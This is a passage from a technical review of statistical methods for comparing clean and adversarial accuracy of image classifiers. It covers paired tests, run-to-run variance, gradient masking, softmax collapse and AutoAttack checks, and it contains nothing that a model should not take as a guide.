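The 95% interval is d ± 1.96 × SE. The same method works for robust accuracy if "right" means right both before and after the attack. The table applies it to two hypothetical models tested on 10,000 images.

| | Only A right | Only B right | B's gain (points) | p-value | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 120 | 150 | 0.3 | 0.07 | −0.02 to 0.62 |
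| Under attack | 300 | 500 | 2.0 | below 0.001 | 1.45 to 2.55 |

If both models had about 85% clean accuracy and a researcher ignored the pairing, the clean interval would run from about −0.7 to 1.3, three times as wide.

The benefit of pairing depends on how often the models err on the same images. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of language-model tests, shows that pairing reduces the variance of the difference by twice the covariance between the models' scores, divided by the number of questions. He calls this reduction "free" because it requires no extra data. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) found that, among 66 ImageNet models, an average pair was both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. The pair therefore disagreed on 15% of images instead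 of 38%, which makes the paired interval more than a third narrower than it would be with independent mistakes.

Similarity also explains why Su and colleagues' subset was so large. All 18 of their models classified 327 of the 1,000 images correctly, whereas the expected number would have been about two if the models had made independent errors at their published rates.

The same gain in accuracy can be clear for one pair of models and doubtful for another, and the accuracies alone do not show which is which. *Decision Models* (2026) compares 11 model configurations on 1,000 cases and gives, for every pair, the number of cases that both, only one or neither got right. In two of the pairs, the models differ by 1.5 points. In the first, the better model alone was right on 21 cases and the other alone on 6, and the interval for the difference is 0.6 to 2.5 points. In the second, those counts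 are 43 and 28, and the interval of −0.2 to 3.0 points includes zero.

The formula for the standard error also shows how many images a study needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the 5% level, the required number is about

n = 7.85 × (variance of the scores) / d²

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) applied this formula to public rankings of language models and found that 11 of 40 pairs of models on one leaderboard had too few questions to resolve the displayed gap. In the hypothetical clean comparison above, detecting a true gain of 0.3 points with the same reliability would take about 23,500 images. CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images, enough to detect gains of about 0.46 points or more at this rate of disagreement. Many claims that clean accuracy "did not change" concern differences smaller than 0.46 points.

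The normal approximation behind z is poor when the models disagree on few images. An exact version of the test uses the coin-toss probabilities directly, but it tends to be too cautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared the versions and preferred either the ordinary approximation or a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. The choice rarely matters unless p is close to the significance threshold. In one such case from Kotawala, a gap of 0.46 points on 10,042 questions gives a p of 0.049 with the approximation and 0.054 with the exact test. It would be unwise to base a conclusion on the difference between those two values.

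### Showing that clean accuracy has not changed

The hypothetical clean gain has a p-value of 0.07, so a paper could correctly report that clean accuracy did not change significantly while robust accuracy rose by two points. This would not establish that clean accuracy stayed the same, because the interval includes both zero and a gain of 0.6 points. Fewer images would widen the interval, so a small enough test set can make almost any change in clean accuracy non-significant.

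Showing that two accuracies are practically equal requires a different test. The researcher first chooses an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then tests whether the true difference is above the negative margin and whether it is below the positive one. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the researcher can conclude that the accuracies are equivalent within the margin. The researcher can also run both tests at once by checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% on its own side.

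The 90% interval for the hypothetical clean gain is 0.03 to 0.57 points. The models fail an equivalence test with a margin of 0.5 points because the true gain could plausibly exceed it. The data therefore establish neither a difference nor equivalence, and an accurate report would say that clean accuracy rose by between zero and about 0.6 points.

In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Asare, Sagoe and Kissi (2026) compared two networks of very different design on 4,000 images of the digestive tract. The networks had accuracies of 92.12% and 91.70%. The 90% interval for the difference was −0.33 to 1.18 points, inside the 3-point margin they had fixed before running the cross-validation. They also report the smallest margin at which the networks would count as equivalent, so that readers who find 3 points too generous can apply a stricter one. The networks would not count as equivalent at a margin of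 1 point.

A three-point margin would be far too wide for most robustness studies, where the robust gain may be only two points. It is more useful to base the margin on how much robust accuracy a given clean gain could explain. If conditional robustness is about 50% and stays constant, each extra point of clean accuracy adds half a point of robust accuracy. Even a clean gain at the top of the 95% interval, 0.62 points, would then explain only about 0.3 points of the two-point robust gain. The newly correct images might be unusually robust, but there are only 150 of them, so they can account for at most 1.5 points. Some of the gain must therefore come from images that both models classify correctly.

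This reasoning does not require equal clean accuracies. To claim that robustness rose by more than clean accuracy explains, a researcher can put an upper bound on clean accuracy's contribution, or measure it exactly if results for each image are available. Only the stronger claim that clean accuracy stayed level requires evidence that the clean accuracies are equivalent.

### Testing the change in robustness directly

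A significant robust gain and a non-significant clean gain don't show that the two properties moved separately, because gains of the same size can have different p-values. Suppose that on 10,000 clean images, only A is right on 100 and only B is right on 140, a gain of 0.4 points with a p-value of 0.01. Under attack, only A is right on 380 and only B is right on 420. The gain is again 0.4 points, but the p-value is 0.16 because the models disagree on many more images.

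*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a guide for authors and reviewers, calls this error very common. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* cites an analysis of 520 neuroscience articles in which about half of those whose design allowed the error made it. More recently, *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* examined 200 articles and found that 111 had inferred a difference between the sexes from separate tests in males and females. These surveys cover other fields, but a machine-learning paper that tests clean and robust accuracy separately risks the same mistake.

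The remedy is to test the quantity that the claim is about. If the claim is that B protects correctly classified images better than A, McNemar's test can compare the models on the images both classify correctly, counting those that stay right under attack for only one of them. In the example with 800 shared images, A keeps 400 and B keeps 440, but the verdict depends on how far these overlap:

| Shared images robust only for A | Shared images robust only for B | p-value | 95% interval for B's gain (points) |
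|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 0.002 | 1.9 to 8.1 |
| 200 | 240 | 0.06 | −0.1 to 10.1 |

Testing whether robust accuracy gained more points than clean accuracy is a poor substitute for testing whether conditional robustness improved. If conditional robustness stays at 50%, robust accuracy should rise by only half as many points as clean accuracy, so equal gains would mean that a larger share of correctly classified images stays correct under attack.

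### Variation between training runs

McNemar's test compares two particular trained networks. A claim about a training method is broader, because running the same method with a different random seed for the initial weights and data order would produce a different network.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, measured this variation by training a CIFAR-10 network 60,000 times with the same recipe. After 64 epochs, clean accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. Jordan then split the test set in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so nearly all of their advantage came from chance successes on particular images. Within each run, errors on borderline images appeared to be random and nearly independent of each other, which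 would produce a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.15.

Two runs of the same recipe disagree at random on borderline images. McNemar's test of clean accuracy already allows for this, because those disagreements are counted in b and c. It would not allow for differences in true accuracy between runs, which Jordan found after short training, in unstable training, and when the test images came from a different distribution from the training images.

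Accuracy under attack may not behave so well. Most published estimates of its variation come from a handful of runs:

- In *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), five runs of standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 had standard deviations of 0.34 points for clean accuracy, 0.25 under PGD with 20 steps and 0.28 under AutoAttack.
- *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) reports 0.18 points under PGD with 100 steps, also from five runs on CIFAR-10.
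- *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) reports 0.15 points under PGD on a version of CIFAR-100 with unequal class sizes.
- *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) has much larger figures for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, 0.61 and 0.74 points for two training methods with four runs each.

Independent random outcomes on 10,000 images cannot produce a standard deviation above 0.5 points. So if the last of these papers used the whole test set, some of its runs were probably more robust than others in a way that would carry over to new images. But four or five runs give only a rough estimate, and the true standard deviation could easily be half the reported value or more than twice it.

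The most extreme case concerns certified robustness, the share of inputs for which software can prove that no adversarial example exists within the budget. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in their random seeds. Clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, while certified robustness at one budget averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

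The contrast is less stark than it appears, because Le and Cao stopped each run when its test accuracy reached 99.4%, which forced the clean accuracies to be nearly equal, and they report the budget at which the runs differed most. They also certified only 100 images per network, but sampling that few images could explain a standard deviation of about 5 points, not 29. When they split the images in half, the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with a correlation of at least 0.966. So the seed made a real difference to these networks' certified robustness that clean accuracy did not reveal. On a second dataset, photographs of the surface of Mars, the correlation fell as low as 0.311.

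A comparison of training methods therefore needs several runs of each, and the number of runs limits what a test can detect. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026), a study of fine-tuned image classifiers, points out that the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses only the order and signs of the differences, cannot give a p-value below 0.25 with three pairs of runs. If the two methods were equally good, all three differences would still favour the same method one time in four. With five pairs the lowest possible p-value is 0.06, so the test needs at least six to reach significance at the 5% level. A t-test can reach significance with fewer runs, but it relies on a standard deviation that is poorly estimated from so few. The same study could not use McNemar's test on one dataset because an earlier experiment had saved only total accuracies, which is a reason to save the prediction for every image.

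Repeating an evaluation is not a substitute for testing on more images. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) separates the noise in a model's predictions from the noise in the choice of questions, and notes that repeated runs on the same questions reveal only the prediction noise. A network's score could stay within 0.1 points across runs, and the network could still lead another only because the test images happened to favour it.

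### Attack randomness, small samples and the best checkpoint

Attacks such as PGD and Square Attack also involve chance, but this barely changes the results on a full test set. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack* (2021) repeated its attack four times on each of four CIFAR-10 defences, and the results had a standard deviation of about 0.01 points. Croce and colleagues found similarly small fluctuations when they repeated AutoAttack with four seeds. Changing the software version had a larger effect in their tests, moving one model's clean accuracy by up to 0.16 points on 5,000 images. Stable results are not evidence that an attack is strong, because an attack that misses the same adversarial examples every time also gives stable results.

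The number of attacked images matters far more. Strong attacks are slow, so researchers sometimes run them on only part of the test set. With 10,000 images, the evidence for the hypothetical two-point robust gain is very strong. If the models disagreed at the same rate on 1,000 images, A alone would be robust on 30 images and B alone on 50, which gives a p-value of 0.03 and an interval of roughly 0.3 to 3.7 points. On 100 images the counts would be 3 and 5, which give no real evidence of a difference.

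Selecting among checkpoints can also create an apparent gain. A training run passes through many checkpoints, and if a researcher reports the one with the highest robust accuracy on the test set, that accuracy is partly due to luck. With ten equally good and independent candidates, the best will score about 1.5 standard deviations above their average. That is 0.4 points if the standard deviation is 0.25 and over a point if it is 0.7. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble one another, so the inflation within a single run is usually smaller. Mania and colleagues prove that similarity between models also limits how far a test set overstates the accuracy of the best one. McNemar's test doesn't correct for this selection, since it assumes that nobody chose the models using the test images.

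Picking the best checkpoint on the test images turns noise into an apparent gain. Choosing the checkpoint on separate validation images and attacking the test images once avoids this problem. Another option is to average results over several checkpoints, which reduces the noise. Wang compared two training runs of a language model on 500 programming tasks. The paired difference had a z-score of 1.7 with one checkpoint from each run, and 3.5 when each task's result was averaged over five consecutive checkpoints.

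### More clean training in a 2026 ablation

An ablation changes one component of a method to find out what it contributes. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, ran one that bears directly on whether clean and robust accuracy move together. Their network receives the perturbation budget as an extra input and trains on a mixture of five budgets from 0 to 8/255. The ablation raises the share of training on clean images (a budget of zero) from 20% to 50%. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results under a 20-step PGD attack for a small network, ResNet-18, and a much wider one, WideResNet-28-10.

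| Clean share of training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, 8/255 | WideResNet, clean | WideResNet, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 92.08% | 43.45% | 94.19% | 48.27% |
| 33% | 92.77% | 44.85% | 94.56% | 46.63% |
| 43% | 93.85% | 45.16% | 94.35% | 45.36% |
| 50% | 93.62% | 44.23% | 94.91% | 43.71% |

Raising the clean share from 20% to 33% increased clean accuracy in both networks. Robust accuracy rose by 1.40 points in the small network and fell by 1.64 in the wide one. The effect of clean training on robustness could depend on network size, or the difference could be noise.

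Hou and Liu report no repeated runs or error bars and do not state how many images they attacked. They probably used all 10,000 test images, because no whole number of correct images out of 1,000 or 5,000 gives 43.45%. Without results for each image, readers can calculate only unpaired intervals, which run from about 0.0 to 2.8 points for the rise and from −3.0 to −0.3 points for the fall. Pairing would probably narrow both intervals, so the choice of test images is unlikely to fully explain the changes.

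Variation between training runs is harder to rule out. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 times that of one run. If one run has a standard deviation of 0.25 points, as in the standard adversarial training described above, 95% of chance differences fall within 0.7 points, and both changes are larger than that. If the standard deviation is 0.7 points, the limit rises to 1.9 points, which is more than either change. Nobody has published the standard deviation for this network.

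The claim that the two networks respond differently needs its own test, and the evidence for it is somewhat stronger. Their changes differ by 3.04 points, more than the 95% limit for chance, which is 1.0 or 2.7 points depending on which standard deviation applies. But the networks diverge most at this step, and a comparison picked for that reason will look more significant than it is.

The full range of settings is more informative than a single step. The wide network's robust accuracy falls each time the clean share rises. The total drop is 4.56 points, more than either estimate of run-to-run variation can explain. The small network's robust accuracy rises by 1.71 points and then loses about half of that gain. On CIFAR-100, neither network's robust accuracy changes by more than about a point, and neither shows a steady trend. So more clean training probably made the wide network less robust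 to this attack on CIFAR-10, but its effect on the small network is unresolved.

Even that conclusion is limited, because the table's clean figures come from a network set to expect no attack, while its robust figures come from the same network set to expect a budget of 8/255. With a clean share of 43%, the small network's clean accuracy was 93.85% at the first setting and 87.44% at the second. Its conditional robustness at 8/255 is therefore 52%, not the 48% that the table implies. Hou and Liu don't report clean accuracy at the 8/255 setting for the other shares, so readers can't calculate how conditional robustness changed with the share.

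PGD is also a weak guide to these networks' true robustness. At the clean shares used for Hou and Liu's main results, 43% for the small network and 33% for the wide one, the stronger AutoAttack reduced robust accuracy to 25.28% and 24.47%, about 20 points below the PGD figures. They do not report AutoAttack results for the other shares, and a gain or loss of one or two points under PGD could easily be reversed under AutoAttack.

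The choice of clean share also affects the main results. At 8/255 under PGD, an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18 has 43.10% robust accuracy in their tests. Their method beats it by 2.06 points with the 43% share they chose, the best of the four, but by only 0.35 points with the 20% share. If they made that choice on the test images, part of the lead comes from selecting the best share. Five or six runs at each share would detect a 1.4-point change about 80% of the time, even with the larger estimate of run-to-run variation.

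## Checking that the attack is strong enough

When Hou and Liu replaced PGD with AutoAttack, the measured robust accuracy of their networks fell by about 20 points, although the networks themselves had not changed. Because accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, an attack that works less well on one of two models can create a false difference between them. Let U be the measured figure, R the true one, and M the share of inputs on which an adversarial example exists but the attack misses it. Then U = R + M, and for two models

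U₂ − U₁ = (R₂ − R₁) + (M₂ − M₁)

Running the same attack on both models removes the last term only if the attack misses equally often on both. Two CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255 show how large that term can be. The middle column uses Auto-PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss. Auto-PGD is the version of PGD in AutoAttack that sets its own step size.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
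|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 89.69% | 61.74% | 59.53% |
| Zhang and Xu, 2020 | 90.25% | 71.40% | 36.45% |

The second network has almost the same clean accuracy as the first but is 23.1 points less robust under AutoAttack. Under Auto-PGD alone, it looks 9.7 points more robust, so it would wrongly appear to be a clear example of robustness improving independently of accuracy.

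The second network shows signs of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are misleading or vanish, so gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist. Some defences cause it deliberately, for instance by adding a step that has no useful gradient. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, points out that networks can also learn it during training, without any obvious cause in their design. This is a particular risk in experiments that vary the degree of fit, because fitting the training data more closely can itself weaken the attack, for example by enlarging the logits, the scores a network gives each class before softmax turns them into probabilities.

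### What large logits do to the gradient

A classifier predicts the class with the largest logit, so multiplying all its logits by 10 does not change its prediction on any input. Clean accuracy, true robust accuracy and minimum distortion therefore stay the same, but the cross-entropy loss and its gradient change.

Training can produce this kind of growth. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trained small networks without regularisation, mainly on modular arithmetic. Once a network classified every training example correctly, its updates mostly scaled up the logits, which lowers the loss without changing any prediction. A later checkpoint can therefore have larger logits than an earlier one and be no more robust. If accuracy under attack rises long after training and test accuracy have plateaued, anyone reporting this as delayed robustness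 has to rule out larger logits as the cause.

Softmax gives class i the probability pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ), where z stands for the logits. The cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, where y is the true class, and its gradient with respect to the pixels is

∇L = (p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ

with the sum running over the wrong classes. Before taking exponentials, standard software subtracts the largest logit from all of them. If the true class has the largest logit, it then contributes exactly 1 to the denominator, and a class whose logit is lower by g contributes e⁻ᵍ. A 32-bit number has about seven significant digits, so adding anything smaller than about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 gives 1 again. The table shows what happens with two classes.

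| Logit gap | e⁻ᵍ | Computed p_y | True class's term, p_y − 1 | Wrong class's term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.9933 | −0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 110 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The true class's term becomes zero at a gap of about 16.6. With several other classes, the threshold applies to the sum of their contributions, so nine equally unlikely classes would each have to be about 18.8 below the true one. Prieto and colleagues named this rounding failure softmax collapse.

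The wrong classes' terms stay above zero until the gap is much larger, because the software computes them without adding them to 1. *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023) gives 103.28 as the gap at which they become zero, while *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives about 88. The figures differ because systems treat numbers below about 10⁻³⁸ differently. The 32-bit format can store these numbers only at reduced precision, and some systems replace them with zero.

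### The direction PGD then follows

Under the ℓ∞ norm, PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so tiny gradients don't slow it down. Between the two thresholds it still takes full steps, but their direction depends only on the sign of Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ. These steps raise the logits of the wrong classes, mainly the runner-up's, without accounting for their effect on the true class.

Suppose brightening a pixel raises the runner-up's logit at a rate of 1 and the true class's at a rate of 3. The attack needs to darken the pixel to narrow the gap, but with the true class's term missing, it brightens the pixel and widens the gap. The gradient's sign is still correct for pixels that push the two logits in opposite directions, so the attack should weaken in this range without failing completely. Above the upper threshold every term is zero, so PGD doesn't move from its starting point, and the measured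 robust accuracy is roughly the clean accuracy.

This account of the range between the thresholds is an inference from the arithmetic. Prieto et al. and Barron et al. studied training, not attacks. Yu and Xu studied attacks, but they analyse only the upper threshold, and they write the gradient in terms of the gaps between logits, so the true class's contribution never drops out.

Barron and colleagues repair the loss by computing p_y − 1 as −s/(1 + s), where s is the sum of the wrong classes' contributions. The numerator keeps its value even when the denominator rounds to 1. In one modular arithmetic task without weight decay, test accuracy under the standard loss fell from 61% to 23% when training reached the threshold, but reached 85% under the repaired loss. An attack using the repaired loss should recover the correct direction up to the second threshold, though Barron and colleagues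 did not test this.

They also note that such large margins are uncommon in standard large-scale training. Softmax collapse weakens the training gradient at the same margin where it weakens the attack's gradient, so ordinary 32-bit training with cross-entropy probably doesn't push margins far beyond 17. The lower threshold is therefore more relevant for long runs on small datasets, though there is less direct evidence of its effect on attacks.

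### Attacks at different logit scales

Direct evidence for the upper threshold comes from a 2019 CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, which was trained with a method called neural level sets and has logit gaps in the thousands. Its clean accuracy is 81.30%. In Yu and Xu's tests, its accuracy was still 79.12% after 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy, which would make it one of the most robust networks of its time. When they rescaled the logits at every step to hold the gap between the top two at about 1, the same attack reduced accuracy to 40.06%. Croce and Hein had already found that nearly all of this network's computed gradient entries were zero, and that dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make PGD effective.

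The scale of the logits also affects the attack when the gradient doesn't vanish. Yu and Xu attacked a network trained with TRADES, whose logit gaps are below 10, at a range of fixed scales, and found the attack strongest when the gap was near 1. They attribute the weaker results at smaller and larger gaps to rounding error. But when they repeated the test in 64-bit arithmetic, which makes rounding errors far smaller, ordinary PGD gave nearly the same robust accuracy. More likely, scale changes how the gradient weights the wrong classes. Small logits give them all similar weight, including classes the attack has little chance of reaching, while large logits put almost all the weight on the runner-up.

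The exact scale seems to matter little once it is roughly right. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, derived a separate scaling factor for every image and step. On their CIFAR-10 models, these factors lowered measured robust accuracy by at most 0.2 points compared with the fixed gap of 1.

### The DLR loss

AutoAttack handles scale by adding a second loss function that doesn't depend on it. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio, or DLR, is

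DLR = −(z_y − largest wrong logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is negative when the model is right and positive when it is wrong, so an attack tries to raise it. If the true class has a logit of 30 and the next two have 10 and 5, the DLR is −(30 − 10)/(30 − 5), or −0.8. Dividing all the logits by 10 gives −2/2.5, which is also −0.8. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the DLR either. A gap of 20 eliminates the true class's term in cross-entropy, but it does not affect the DLR in the same way because the formula contains no exponentials.

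In Croce and Hein's tests on 43 models, the choice of loss mattered more than the choice of step size. The best fixed-step PGD with cross-entropy reduced average robust accuracy to 54.84%. Auto-PGD reduced it to 54.00% with the same loss and to 48.53% with DLR.

DLR ignores most of the logits, so it is sometimes a weaker loss than cross-entropy. On one adversarially trained ResNet-50, Yu and Xu measured 52.81% accuracy with DLR and 51.56% with cross-entropy. AutoAttack therefore runs both. It also aims the DLR attack at nine wrong classes in turn, which greatly lowers the measured accuracy of some models. For the Zhang and Xu network in the first table, accuracy fell from 49.40% to 37.54%.

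### Checks on an attack

Researchers use several further checks, which catch different failures.

| Check | Warning sign | Failure it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| More steps, other step sizes, more restarts | Accuracy keeps falling | The attack stopped too early or got stuck |
| Gradient-free attack | It beats the gradient-based attack | Gradients vanish or mislead |
| Rescaled logits | Accuracy is lower at another scale | The loss depends on the size of the logits |
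| Much larger budget | Accuracy stays well above zero | The attack misses even very easy targets |
| Certified lower bound | It lies far below accuracy under attack | Many inputs may have undiscovered adversarial examples |

**Steps and restarts.** In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) examined logit squeezing, a defence that penalises large logits. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3 (pixel values run from 0 to 1), accuracy was 70.6% under an attack with 40 small PGD steps, 39.0% with 200 much larger steps, and 5.0% when the 200-step attack was repeated from 10,000 random starting points. Plots of the loss around individual images showed many local maxima where an attack could get stuck. Large logits cannot explain why the weaker attacks failed, because the defence penalises them.

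The weak attack also put two defenses in the wrong order. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255, accuracy under ten PGD steps was 27.0% for logit squeezing and 18.6% for a network trained on an equal mix of clean and adversarial images. With 400 steps and 100 restarts, accuracy fell to 1.7% for logit squeezing and 7.3% for the other network.

**Rescaled logits.** Adding steps does not always reveal that an attack is too weak. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Hitaj, Masi and colleagues, 2021) examines GAIRAT, a method that gives more weight to training images near the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, GAIRAT had 53.76% accuracy under 20-step PGD, against 46.73% for standard adversarial training, and running 200 steps barely changed its score. Multiplying the logits by 10 before computing the loss cut GAIRAT's accuracy to 43.89%. The same change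 weakened the attack on the standard network, whose accuracy rose to 52.61%. A fair comparison has to try several scales and use the lowest accuracy for each network. By that measure, GAIRAT trails standard adversarial training by 2.8 points instead of leading by 7.0.

**Gradient-free attacks.** An attack that can use gradients has more information than one that cannot, so it should do at least as well. It did much worse on a 2020 network by Pang and colleagues, which has 93.52% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy under AutoAttack. In Croce and Hein's tests, the gradient-based Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left the network with 89.48% accuracy, while the gradient-free Square Attack left it with 35.82%.

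Passing the check is much weaker evidence than failing it. Against logit squeezing on MNIST, Mosbach and colleagues' gradient-free attack left 54.1% accuracy, more than ten times what PGD with restarts left. Gomes tested a network trained with gradient clipping, which limits the size of each training update. PGD left 11.5% accuracy and a gradient-free attack left 41.0%, which is the normal order, but AutoAttack reduced accuracy to zero.

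**Larger budgets.** An attack that may change every pixel by the full range can turn any image into any other, so the true robust accuracy at that budget is zero for every classifier that assigns at least two different labels. In Gomes's tests, the Zhang and Xu network still had 4% accuracy under PGD with no limit. The trend at smaller budgets was a clearer sign that the attack was too weak. Doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered this network's accuracy under PGD only from 73.5% to 70.0%, while the Carmon network's fell from 59.0% to 33.0%.

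Accuracy under attack should also never rise with the budget, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. One of Gomes's networks scored 77.0% under a single-step attack at 8/255 and 88.5% at 16/255, although its clean accuracy was only 71.0%. An attack that succeeds with an unlimited budget may still be weak at the budget being tested. Another network in the same tests fell to 0% without a limit, but at 8/255 it scored 67.5% under PGD and 39.0% under AutoAttack.

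### Certified lower bounds

These checks can reveal a weak attack but cannot prove that an attack is strong. Certificates, the proofs of robustness that Le and Cao used, provide a lower bound on robust accuracy. The true value lies between the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly with such a proof and the model's accuracy under attack.

For one MNIST network with a budget of 0.3, Croce and Hein report a certified lower bound of 93.32% on robust accuracy and an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack, so no future attack can lower the AutoAttack result by more than 0.64 percentage points. A certificate can also show that one model is more robust than another. If model B's certified accuracy is higher than model A's accuracy under attack, B is more robust on those test images, whatever attacks anyone invents later.

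Few comparisons can use certified bounds. Mosbach and colleagues note that these bounds are usually too low to be informative unless training deliberately raises them. Someone studying the effect of longer training or noisier labels can't add that kind of training without changing the models under study. In 2018, certification methods also did not scale to ImageNet.

### What remains uncertain after AutoAttack

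Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. For ordinary adversarially trained networks, there is good but indirect evidence that AutoAttack comes close to the true robust accuracy, because different strong attacks give similar results. On the standard TRADES network, for example, Yu and colleagues' single attack with 100 steps left 53.27% accuracy, and AutoAttack left 53.08%. On the Atzmon network, Yu and Xu's rescaled attack left 40.06%, slightly below AutoAttack's 40.22%. However, the attacks could all miss the same adversarial examples and still agree.

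AutoAttack can overestimate robustness by much more for unusual models. Croce and Hein tested a 2020 network by Xiao and colleagues whose output jumps abruptly as the input changes, which makes gradients unhelpful to an attacker. AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 18.50%, almost entirely through Square Attack. A longer run of Square Attack with ten restarts reduced accuracy to 8.0% on 500 images.

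Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, produced a far larger error with ordinary components. They placed a small image-denoising network in front of a trained classifier, froze the classifier, and adversarially trained the front end for at most one epoch at a very low learning rate. Clean accuracy hardly changed, and 50 steps of PGD with five restarts lowered accuracy by only a few points. They then built an ensemble of three such models that chose one at random for each prediction. When the classifiers behind the front ends were also adversarially trained, the CIFAR-10 ensemble had 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but 18.2% under an adaptive attack, one designed for that defence.

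Randomness caused part of this failure, since Square Attack was partly effective against these models without the random choice. AutoAttack's version for randomised models contains only gradient-based attacks, and the standard version only prints a warning when it detects a randomised model. RobustBench does not accept randomised models for its leaderboard. But the gradient masking came from a brief period of extra training, in a fully differentiable network with a shortcut connection that normally helps gradients flow. A study that compares checkpoints of a single network therefore needs the full set of attacks at every checkpoint, because a result that holds early in training may not hold later.

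## Surveys of many trained models

The most direct way to look for a link between clean accuracy and robustness is to attack many trained networks and compare the results. In two early surveys of ImageNet networks, Rozsa and colleagues (2016) found that more accurate networks were harder to fool, while Su and colleagues (2018) found that they were easier to fool. Su and colleagues warned that developers who pursue accuracy alone may lose robustness.

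### Why two ImageNet surveys disagreed

Both surveys measured how large a change the attack needed to make, averaged over images. They differed in almost everything else.

| | 2016 survey | 2018 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 8, with clean accuracy from 56.8% to 74.9% | 18, from 41.5% to 82.7% |
| Images | 10,000 training images that all eight classify correctly | 1,000 validation images, minus each network's own errors |
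| Attack | Follows a single gradient until the label changes | Recomputes the gradient at every step and searches for the smallest change that works |
| Aim of the attack | Any wrong class, or the runner-up | A wrong class picked at random |

The choice of networks can't fully explain the surveys' different rankings. Both include AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers, though the ResNet versions differ slightly. Rozsa and colleagues rank the ResNets as the most robust of their eight networks, but in the later survey AlexNet and both VGG networks are more robust than the 152-layer ResNet.

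The 2016 survey's use of training images is a more likely cause. A network that fits its training set closely tends to classify those images by a wide margin, so an attack has to change them more. The more accurate networks in the survey may have fitted the training images better, an advantage that might not carry over to new images. Su and colleagues avoided this problem by using validation images. They found the same trend when they used only the 327 images that all 18 networks classify correctly, so the trend does not depend on testing each network on different images.

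The attacks also differ. Rozsa and colleagues used methods that compute one gradient per image and follow it in a straight line. The distance to a wrong answer along that line can be much longer than the shortest distance, especially if the gradient soon changes direction. In their tiger shark example, changing pixels by at most 1 out of 255 fooled VGG-16, while the 152-layer ResNet needed a change of 9. That difference may partly reflect robustness and partly a poor search direction in the deeper network. The iterative attacks in the later survey succeeded on nearly every image, so they probably came closer to finding the smallest change.

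The trend Su and colleagues report is based on the distance to a randomly chosen class, though they also ran untargeted attacks. The nearest wrong class, which determines minimum distortion, is usually much closer than one chosen at random from the 999 wrong classes. Training could move the nearest boundaries away from an image and still make distant classes easier to reach.

Their ℓ2 results have another problem, which makes networks with larger inputs look more fragile. The networks accept images of different sizes, so Su and colleagues divided the length of each change by the number of pixels. But if an attack changes every pixel by the same amount, the Euclidean length grows only with the square root of the number of pixels. The public version of NASNet, the most accurate network in the survey, takes images 331 pixels wide, compared with 224 for VGG, so the same change per pixel would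 give NASNet a figure about a third lower. The ℓ∞ results don't have this problem and show the same trend.

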